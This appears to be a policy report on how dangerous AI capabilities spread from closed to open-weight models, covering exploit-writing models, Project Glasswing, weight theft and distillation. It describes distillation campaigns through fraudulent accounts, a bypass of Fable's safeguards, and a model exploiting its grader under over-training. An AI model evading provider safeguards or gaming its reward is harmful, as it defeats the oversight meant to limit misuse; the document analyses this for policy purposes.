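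| Biology and chemistry, Critical | No trial has tested experts with an open model in the laboratory | Unknown |

OpenAI measures its High level for biology against the tools available in 2021. Active Site's trial included a group with internet access but no language models, which is close to that baseline. The trial is therefore nearly a direct test of the threshold, but it tested the closed models of 2025, and its result was inconclusive. OpenAI also tried training gpt-oss for biological misuse, and the model stayed below the High level, but stronger open models have appeared since.

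The evaluations of newer open models don't fill this gap. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 itself on biological tasks, not a person using it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and a detailed wrong answer could set a beginner back by weeks. There is even less evidence on chemistry, which neither the trials nor these two misuse evaluations tested separately.

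## What a lag of months does and does not prevent

GLM-5.3 could write complete exploits by itself about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. During those months, only people with access to a closed model had that ability. A delay like this gives defenders some time but can't keep an ability from attackers permanently. Its value depends on what defenders get done before it ends.

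### The threshold argument

If closed models pass a hazard threshold at date *T* and open models follow after a lag *L*, then from *T* + *L* onwards anyone can get a model above the threshold, and nobody can recall the released copies. A longer lag delays this but doesn't prevent it.

Open models falling further behind would not help either. Suppose the best closed model scores 160 on a general index and gains 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI measured, while the best open model scores 152 and gains 12.

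| Level | Closed models reach it after | Open models reach it after | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| 180 | 17 months | 28 months | 11 months |
| 200 | 34 months | 48 months | 14 months |

After four years the gap has doubled, from 8 points to 16, but open models have still passed every level in the table. The time they need to reach a threshold is their distance from it divided by their rate of improvement, so it doesn't depend on how fast closed models improve.

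The argument would fail if open models stopped improving before they reached the threshold. A shortage of chips or money might cause that. A natural limit on performance probably wouldn't, because smaller developers catch up when the leaders reach it (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). The argument would also fail if every developer able to reach the threshold kept its model closed. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, but one firm's decision changes little while others publish equally strong models. It is too late for either to happen with exploit writing, since GLM-5.3 is already public. Either could still matter in biology, where nobody has shown that an open model gives a beginner serious help in the laboratory.

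Better defences can also raise the dangerous level, because an attacker then needs a more capable model. Suppose the level stands at 170 and defences raise it by 6 points a year. An open model that starts 18 points below and improves by 12 points a year now closes the gap at only 6 points a year, so it takes three years to reach the level instead of 18 months. If defences raised the level by 12 points a year, the model would never reach it. Better defences can even make a published model less dangerous than it was at release, which no later change in release policy can do.

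### Dangers that depend on who is ahead

Some attacks become possible once a model reaches a certain level of skill, even if everyone else has better models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner gives the example of a model that could help a novice hack the US power grid. Governments can keep track of the most advanced models because training them takes enormous computing clusters. But the computing power needed for a given level of capability keeps falling, and Toner notes that it often drops from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip in a laptop in only a couple of years.

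Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Enriched uranium is in fact scarce, and the Knight First Amendment Institute says this is why nuclear controls have been somewhat enforceable. Even so, those controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

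Other attacks work only if the attacker finds a flaw before defenders fix it. A browser flaw, for example, is useless to an attacker once the browser's maker has fixed it and delivered the update. If defenders have a model six months ahead of the attackers' model, they may find most of the flaws that the attackers' model could find. The lag protects against these attacks, and could keep doing so as long as defenders stay ahead and fix the flaws they find.

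That protection doesn't reach everyone. A hospital that runs old software stays vulnerable to attacks using a model of modest skill, even if the software's maker fixed the flaw a year ago. In biology, defenders may gain little from a better model. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a program that predicts protein structures might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker program. Even when a model produces a vaccine design, people still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

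### The preparation window

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Pilz and colleagues had earlier called the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". They explain that it would end even if nobody published any weights, because the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time. The cost of training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. If a language model that cost $100 million to train followed the same path, the cost of matching it would fall to $1 million in about three and a half years.

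According to Pilz and colleagues, cheaper training lets more people afford any given level of performance and lets a developer with a fixed budget reach a higher level than before. The richest developers can therefore stay ahead while each ability spreads to everyone else. Publishing weights removes the remaining cost of training, so they advise developers of advanced models to share weights only with responsible researchers.

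Toner's "adaptation buffer" begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, before closed models have it. If they can foresee it *F* months ahead and the lag is *L* months, the buffer lasts *F* + *L* months. If *L* is five and a defence takes a year to put in place, the defence arrives seven months late with no warning, but a month early with eight months' warning.

The buffer therefore grows if evaluators forecast better or developers delay open releases longer. Toner supports both, and objects only to making permanent restriction the goal. Toner thought the buffer for biology had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known threats. The inconclusive 2025 laboratory trial leaves open whether that forecast was early. If it was, more time remains than Toner assumed.

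The time is useful only if people know what to do with it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort the options by where they interrupt the path from a model to serious harm. To protect a power grid, a government could:

- discourage attacks, with better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them abroad (avoidance);
- make attacks fail more often, with AI-assisted security and shared warnings (defence);
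- limit the damage from attacks that succeed, with spare capacity, rapid repair plans and compensation (remedy).

Spare capacity and repair plans are useful even when attackers have the better model, so they are a sensible precaution where defenders can't count on staying ahead.

Toner admits all this may not be enough. The buffer may be too short, power companies may find it very hard to change their security practices, or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. In that case, the lag would disappear without anyone releasing a new model.

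### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use such a window in 2026. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model. At the launch, Anthropic warned that the model's abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

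The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports more than ten thousand serious flaws (of high or critical severity). Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier model.

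Fixing other people's software went much more slowly. Anthropic had also run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

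The backlog then grew. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has followed the project since April. The figures below come from Anthropic's published records and Garrity's counts, and cover flaws of every severity in open-source software.

| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
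| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the ledger's figure of 217 and calls the result damning. But the ledger is probably incomplete, since Garrity had independently found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The total of 37,966 is also a poor basis for judging the project, because it includes thousands of unchecked findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 8 October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 findings.

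A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects by 2 November. Maintainers had patched about 12% of them, including 208 in the roughly eight weeks between the two dates in the table. At that pace, patching the other 4,458 would take more than three years, several times as long as any recent estimate of the lag in cyber skills. Anthropic says it may miss some unannounced patches, but it would have to be missing most patches to change this estimate much.

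Some of the unpatched reports don't matter. By November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports on it. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and the other six were minor. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Wrong and exaggerated reports use up maintainers' time, which is the scarcest resource.

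Garrity also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. But the number would also be low if Glasswing had succeeded, because attackers are least likely to use flaws that defenders find first and, in many cases, fix. Settling the question would require a count of the attacks Glasswing prevented, which nobody can observe directly.

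There is also some dispute about the size of the head start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, attackers using other models could already have found many of the same flaws in April. The evidence that Mythos had a lead is stronger for writing exploits, where Mythos Preview clearly beat the other closed models in CAISI's tests.

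Other closed models soon caught up in at least one kind of attack. In May, Anthropic had still not released a model of this class to the public, because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards. By mid-August, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated attack on The Last Ones, according to UK AISI / CAISI. These models came with safeguards, so their release didn't give this capability to attackers whom the safeguards could stop.

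Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Of the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai considered the model risky enough to delay publishing the weights by two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. Maintainers needed about two weeks to patch a single serious flaw.

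Firefox gives some idea of what Glasswing could and couldn't do. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, controls its own code and fixed hundreds of flaws. But GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six later versions by studying fixes that hadn't reached users. Finding more flaws also helps attackers if the fixes become public before people install them, so defenders need a head start long enough to get fixes to users as well as to find the flaws.

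Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October 2026 Anthropic had merged Glasswing with another access programme to form three tiers of access for defenders. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cuts the time maintainers have before the company makes a flaw public, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Ninety days would use up more than half of a five-month lag, while 30 days uses a fifth. But volunteers have no more hours to work on patches than before, and if they miss the shorter deadline, attackers may learn the details before a patch exists.

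Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can't keep dangerous models from bad actors and should concentrate on tightening security. Uren cites a hacker of limited skill who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten breaches of their usage rules. Uren thinks an open model could now do the same work. This is good evidence that withholding the best models does little against ordinary hacking. The delay may still have helped against harder attacks, since Mozilla and Cloudflare used it to fix or find serious flaws in widely used software.

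### Leaked and stolen weights

If a closed model's weights leak, defenders lose whatever time the lag had left them. Bernardi and colleagues note that someone leaked LLaMA online in 2023, a week after Meta had opened it to researchers. LLaMA was too weak to help attackers much, so the leak doesn't show how much damage one could do now. It does show a risk in the advice to share weights only with responsible researchers, because anyone who receives the file can pass it on.

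A thief may prefer to keep the weights secret. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, governments and major terrorist groups among the possible thieves. A government that stole the weights would face no lag, while everyone else would still have to wait for an open model. Defenders might go on planning as though they had months left.

Developers have been strengthening their security. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved sensitive models onto restricted computing clusters. Both steps should make theft harder. But outsiders can't tell from the number of problems fixed how many remain, or whether any of them could have exposed a model's weights.

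Even a small risk adds up across developers and months. Suppose that each developer with a model above the threshold has an illustrative 1% chance of losing control of its weights in any month, and that the risks are independent. Over a six-month lag, one developer has about a 6% chance of a loss. With five such developers, the chance of at least one loss is 26% over six months and 70% over two years. Holding open models back for longer therefore gains less time than it appears to, unless security also improves.

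## How distillation moves skill from one model to another

Distillation, unlike stealing a model, transfers skill without copying the weights. A developer trains one model, the student, to respond like another model, the teacher. The student may be much smaller, but it can gain much of the teacher's ability. Developers often use their own large models to teach cheaper ones. The developer of an open model can also use a rival's closed model as the teacher, with only an ordinary customer's access.

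### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every word it knows a probability of coming next. Suppose the text so far is "The doctor wrote a" and the next word in the training text is "prescription". In ordinary training, the developer adjusts the model's weights to reduce

−log *s*(prescription),

where *s*(*w*) is the probability that the student gives to the word *w*. This quantity, called the loss, reaches zero only when the student gives "prescription" a probability of 100%. All other words count as equally wrong.

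A teacher gives more guidance. It might put 90% on "prescription", 9% on "letter" and 1% on "song". In distillation, the student learns to match all of these numbers. If *t*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for each word, the loss is

−∑ *t*(*w*) log *s*(*w*),

added up over every word. It is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. From one sentence, the student learns that doctors usually write prescriptions, sometimes letters and hardly ever songs, which would otherwise take many sentences.

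The method got its name from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They give the example of a program that identifies pictures. It may see almost no chance that a BMW is a garbage truck, but it will still think that mistake far more likely than confusing the car with a carrot. The ratios between wrong answers reveal how the teacher generalises, but they hardly affect the loss when the probabilities are tiny. The remedy is to soften the probabilities with a "temperature" *τ*, by raising each one to the power 1/*τ* and rescaling them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, the 90%, 9% and 1% above become about 70%, 22% and 7%. Developers can also mix the two kinds of training:

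total loss = (1 − *λ*) × ordinary loss + *λ* × distillation loss,

where *λ* runs from 0 (no teacher) to 1 (teacher only).

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on a standard test. A smaller one made 146 with ordinary training and 74 with the large network as its teacher. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. Recognising digits is very different from knowing biology or hacking, but leaving a subject out of the student's examples evidently doesn't always stop the student from learning it.

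### Copying from text alone

Customers of a closed model usually see the words it writes but not its probabilities, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. A student can still learn those probabilities from the words if the teacher picks each word at random according to them. In that case "prescription" comes up 90% of the time, "letter" 9% and "song" 1%, and the ordinary loss, averaged over many picks, equals the distillation loss. But the student would see "song" only about once in 100 picks, so an outsider needs more text to make up for the missing probabilities.

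*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, September 2026) gives a rough idea of how much the probabilities matter. Its students had one billion parameters and its teacher had seven billion. The students averaged 44.7% on reasoning tests when they matched the teacher's probabilities, about 38% when they saw only its most likely word, and 26.1% with no teacher. The most likely word alone therefore gave about two thirds of the gain. The teacher made predictions about existing text instead of writing its own, so the experiment didn't test copying through a chat service.

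The simplest way to copy a teacher model's skill from its text is to send it many questions and fine-tune the student on the answers. If the teacher also writes out its reasoning, the student can train on that too and learn the steps as well as the result.

An outsider can also have the teacher grade the student's work and use the grades as a reward in reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, did something similar with one of DeepSeek's own models. They showed DeepSeek-V3 pairs of answers, had it judge each pair four times, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. They then trained a separate model on these pairs to score the answers of their new model, R1. Too much training on such scores teaches a model to exploit the grader's weaknesses, so they used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. Unlike copying answers, grading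 lets the student find solutions the teacher would never have written.

Copying doesn't always require an account with the closed developer, so account bans can't prevent all of it. Gudibande and colleagues built their broadest training set entirely from ChatGPT conversations and answers that were already public. According to Guo and colleagues, some of the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

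### The 2023 dispute over imitation

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA and similar models on text from OpenAI's models. Stanford's Alpaca was an early example. Another was Vicuna, which its developers claimed had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed developers would soon lose their advantage.

Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training their own imitators, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and more imitation data didn't help.

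The imitators had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the imitator 81%. Nearly all the imitator's answers sounded authoritative, and crowd workers without expert knowledge missed the errors in them.

Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of a factual test called Natural Questions. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on that test.

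| Size of imitator | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Narrow imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, while broad imitation made both models worse. The 6,000 answers almost certainly didn't contain most of the facts in the test, so the training probably taught the models to use facts they already had. This fits the researchers' general view that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning helps bring it out. They concluded that open developers should build better starting models instead of relying on imitation.

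That verdict was fair for the imitators of 2023, but it applies less well to imitation in general. They had trained small models on little data, most of it finished answers. They said that a much larger and more varied set of examples might work, though they doubted that collecting one was worthwhile.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

Reasoning models gave imitators better material to copy because they write out their reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, released openly in January 2025, tries an approach, checks it, and goes back when it finds a mistake. On contest mathematics, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, averaged 711 tokens for its whole response.

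Guo and colleagues used R1 to produce 800,000 examples, then used these to fine-tune several smaller open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They did not apply reinforcement learning to the smaller models. The table gives these models' scores in per cent.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
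| R1, the teacher | 671 billion (37 billion active at a time) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics, by 28.9% to 9.3%. On the science questions it scored only 33.8%, against 49.9% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing. The student with 7 billion parameters came close to R1 in the MATH column but was far behind it in the other three.

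The 32-billion-parameter student also did worse in some areas than Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2.5 at the same size, according to tests in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The student scored far higher on contest mathematics (70.3% to 15.7%) and clearly higher on science (61.8% to 44.6%), but lower on following precise instructions (23.8% to 36.7%), slightly lower on recalling facts (26.7% to 28.0%) and much lower on a test of chat answers (26.2% to 81.9%). Its mathematics scores therefore make it look closer to a good general assistant than it was.

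Written reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the gains. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples contained about 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times the largest set in the 2023 study. Qwen2.5 was also a stronger starting point than LLaMA, and mathematics and programming are unusually easy to teach by example because a developer can check the answers.

Copying a teacher also worked better than reinforcement learning without one. Guo and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on contest mathematics and 55.0% on science. The student that copied R1 scored 72.6% and 62.1%, and took much less computing to train.

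Epoch AI says in a note that this distillation used R1's probabilities, but Guo and colleagues describe fine-tuning on written samples. Because that method needs only written text, an outsider could also use it on any closed model that shows its full reasoning.

### What limits the student

The students' scores fell with size partly because a small model can't follow everything a large one does. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured loss on ordinary text, where lower is better, and found that it roughly follows

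student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation error.

The error shrinks as the student gets larger and trains on more text. A better teacher lowers the first term, but beyond some point it raises the error by more, because the student can no longer imitate the teacher as closely. A stronger teacher can then produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap.

The 2026 experiment with one-billion-parameter students showed the same effect on reasoning tests. With the standard method, students averaged about 36% with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 32% with a 13-billion-parameter one. The developer of a small open model therefore can't assume that the strongest closed model will be the best teacher. The effect should matter less for the large models at the top of the open rankings.

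Distillation can also slow the learning of facts. He et al. compared it with ordinary training on the same text. A moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall in student models that started from scratch. In students that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation raised the reasoning average from 26.1% to about 36%, but recall was 29.0%, compared with 30.3% under ordinary training.

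The facts the students had yet to learn explain this. By that stage, the students had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most confident about, but only 5% of those it was least confident about. When the teacher's confidence is low, it spreads its probability over many words, which gives the student a weaker signal towards the right word than the text itself does.

The loss was small, and it disappeared after both groups went through the same post-training. A modified method used the teacher only where the teacher was confident. It recovered little of the loss at first, with recall at 29.3%, but after post-training it was slightly ahead of ordinary training. Slower learning of facts is a weak barrier to copying, at least in models this small. A more basic barrier is that a student that learns only from a teacher's answers can't pick up facts the answers never mention.

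Imitation also gives the student no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which it has to do in use. The finished solutions it copies show how the teacher recovers from the teacher's mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets the student practice on its own. The development of Olmo 3, a fully open 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much this can add. Ettinger and colleagues first fine-tuned it on written reasoning, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning.

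| Stage of training | AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on written reasoning | 66.2 | 75.8 | 55.7 |
| After training on pairs of answers | 70.7 | 81.9 | 57.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 83.5 | 58.1 |
| After longer reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 83.3 | 56.7 |

The later stages added 12 points in mathematics and 7 or 8 in programming, but almost nothing in science. Reinforcement learning seems to help more on tasks that depend on working through a problem than on those that depend on knowledge. Epoch AI expects firms that copy closed models to also need their own reinforcement learning, because training on copied answers alone is unlikely to teach a model to reason across many kinds of task. Guo and colleagues also thought reinforcement learning could substantially improve their R1 students,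 but left that work to others.

### How much computing distillation saves

Epoch AI estimates that distillation may narrow a gap in computing severalfold, based on three comparisons. In the first, which uses the R1 students, it estimates that a developer without a teacher would need several times as much pretraining computation to match their GPQA scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their MATH scores. This large difference suggests that no single figure describes how much computation distillation saves.

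The second comparison is between Olmo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, which has the same number of parameters. Olmo 3 trained on about a sixth as many tokens, so its pretraining used roughly a sixth of the computation. It scored higher than Qwen 3 on AIME 2025, by 78.1% to 70.9%, but about 10 points lower on science. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in computation as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

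The third comparison is with OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distilled from larger ones. Their speed suggests they have several times fewer parameters, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models often do noticeably worse on tests that need a lot of factual recall. This comparison is better evidence about the cost of running a model than about the cost of training one, since OpenAI had to train the large model first.

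These comparisons measure different things (computation, text and parameters), so they support "several-fold" only loosely. The scaling study suggests the saving also depends on how much training the student gets. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student gets enough computing or text, though larger students take longer. They also found that a developer does better without distillation if it wants only one student and would have to train the teacher first. Someone copying a rival's closed model is in the best position to benefit, because the rival has already paid to train the teacher.

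Epoch AI's estimate therefore seems reasonable for mathematics and programming, but probably too high for broad knowledge. It is also too vague to predict the lag, because a several-fold saving could be threefold or sixfold. In the earlier calculation, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing was 20 months behind if computing grew fourfold a year. A threefold saving would cut that lag to about 10 months, which is longer than any AISI measured for cyber skills in 2026. A sixfold saving would cut it to between 4 and 5 months, near the bottom of AISI's range.

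### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would assign the same probabilities and perform equally well. Real students usually do worse, but some do slightly better. Busbridge and colleagues found that the student had a lower loss than its teacher in some of their runs. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) cites earlier work that also found that a student as large as its teacher can match or beat it.

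One reason a student can outperform a typical teacher is that it can average out the mistakes of several. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models of the same design, which typically identified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly. Averaging their predictions raised this to 61.1%, and a single student trained on that average reached 60.8%. The developer of an open model might gain similarly by copying several closed models at once.

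A developer can also train the student on only the teacher's best answers. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on a single try. When it tried repeatedly and gave its most common answer, it solved 86.7%, and for 90.0% of the problems at least one of 64 tries was right. A student that trains only on correct solutions therefore learns from better examples than the teacher's usual output. Laboratory advice is much harder to filter than programs or mathematics, because somebody would have to carry out the experiment to check it.

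Reinforcement learning offers the most room to go beyond the teacher, because it rewards the student for solving the problem rather than for resembling the teacher. A developer who uses it, though, is doing more than imitating. Gudibande and colleagues considered models trained purely by imitation to be roughly limited to the level of the model they copy, and the later experiments give no evidence that such models can get far beyond it.

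An open model trained only by imitation would therefore stay behind the best closed models, but it could still become dangerous. If, purely for illustration, the hazard threshold were a score of 60% on the science test, R1 would exceed it with 71.5%, and its 32-billion-parameter student would exceed it with 62.1%. The 14-billion-parameter student would fall just short, with 59.1%.

Its progress would also depend on which closed models its developer could access. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, other developers had little of its output to copy. If the strongest models stayed restricted, pure imitators would stop improving at about the level of the best model on public sale until a stronger one went on sale.

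## Copying closed models in the market, and which skills come across

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but developers there can buy access through resellers. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese firms of using such access to train their own models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the firms generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

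| Firm | Exchanges | Skills it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long tasks |

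Anthropic linked the accounts to the firms through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched the metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still active. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

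All this comes from a competitor. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the debate has so far relied on what the targeted companies disclose. TechInformed reported soon afterwards that none of the three firms had replied publicly.

If the figures are right, the amount of text was large. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 learned from about 4 billion. At the same length per exchange, Moonshot would have collected 34 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.5 billion. The useful amounts were probably smaller, since an exchange includes the customer's text as well as Claude's answer. But DeepSeek could still have gained a lot, because it used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and the scoring model it built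 for R1 had needed only 66,000 pairs of answers.

Other American developers made similar complaints. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reports. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a campaign larger than the first three combined. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* reports that the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, through 25,000 accounts.

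### NSTM-4 and the dispute over Kimi K3

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued memorandum NSTM-4. In it he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He said the administration would share intelligence with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. The memorandum named no company and imposed no penalty.

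According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios accepted in the memorandum that copiers can't reproduce a model's full capabilities, but warned that they can strip out its protections.

In July, six days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the firm of distilling the model from Claude Fable. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch between ways of accessing American models, but didn't explain how the government knew this. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment.

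*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian wrote that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so if Moonshot had copied Fable, it would have had to train a frontier model in a record 15 days.

Anthropic had first launched Fable on 9 June and withdrawn it three days later under temporary export controls. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government imposed them after Amazon researchers found a way past the model's safeguards. Moonshot could therefore have had access to Fable for about two and a half weeks before it unveiled K3. At the pace Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, a firm could gather 800,000 exchanges, the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students, in little more than a day.

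Two and a half weeks is far too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so Xian's argument rules out the possibility that K3 was pretrained on Fable's answers. It doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on them, or training on answers from older Claude models, which had been on sale for months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) mentions one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, but its summary doesn't name the firm.

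Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Several AI experts called the accusation of copying political or reckless, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

China's Ministry of Commerce said the charges had no factual basis and that many American companies distil Chinese models, the German broadcaster DW reported. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the same complaint and gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the American firm Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The parallel is weak because Moonshot had published those weights for others to build on. Containment depends on whether distillation transfers the original model's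 skills, regardless of who is right about ownership.

### How much of the catch-up copying explains

Anthropic's February figures suggest that copying isn't the main reason open models keep up. If it were, the firms that copied most should have the best open models. MiniMax had by far the most exchanges, but the leading open models of 2026 came from Moonshot and Z.ai, and Anthropic's account didn't mention Z.ai. This is a rough check, since Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and only with its own models.

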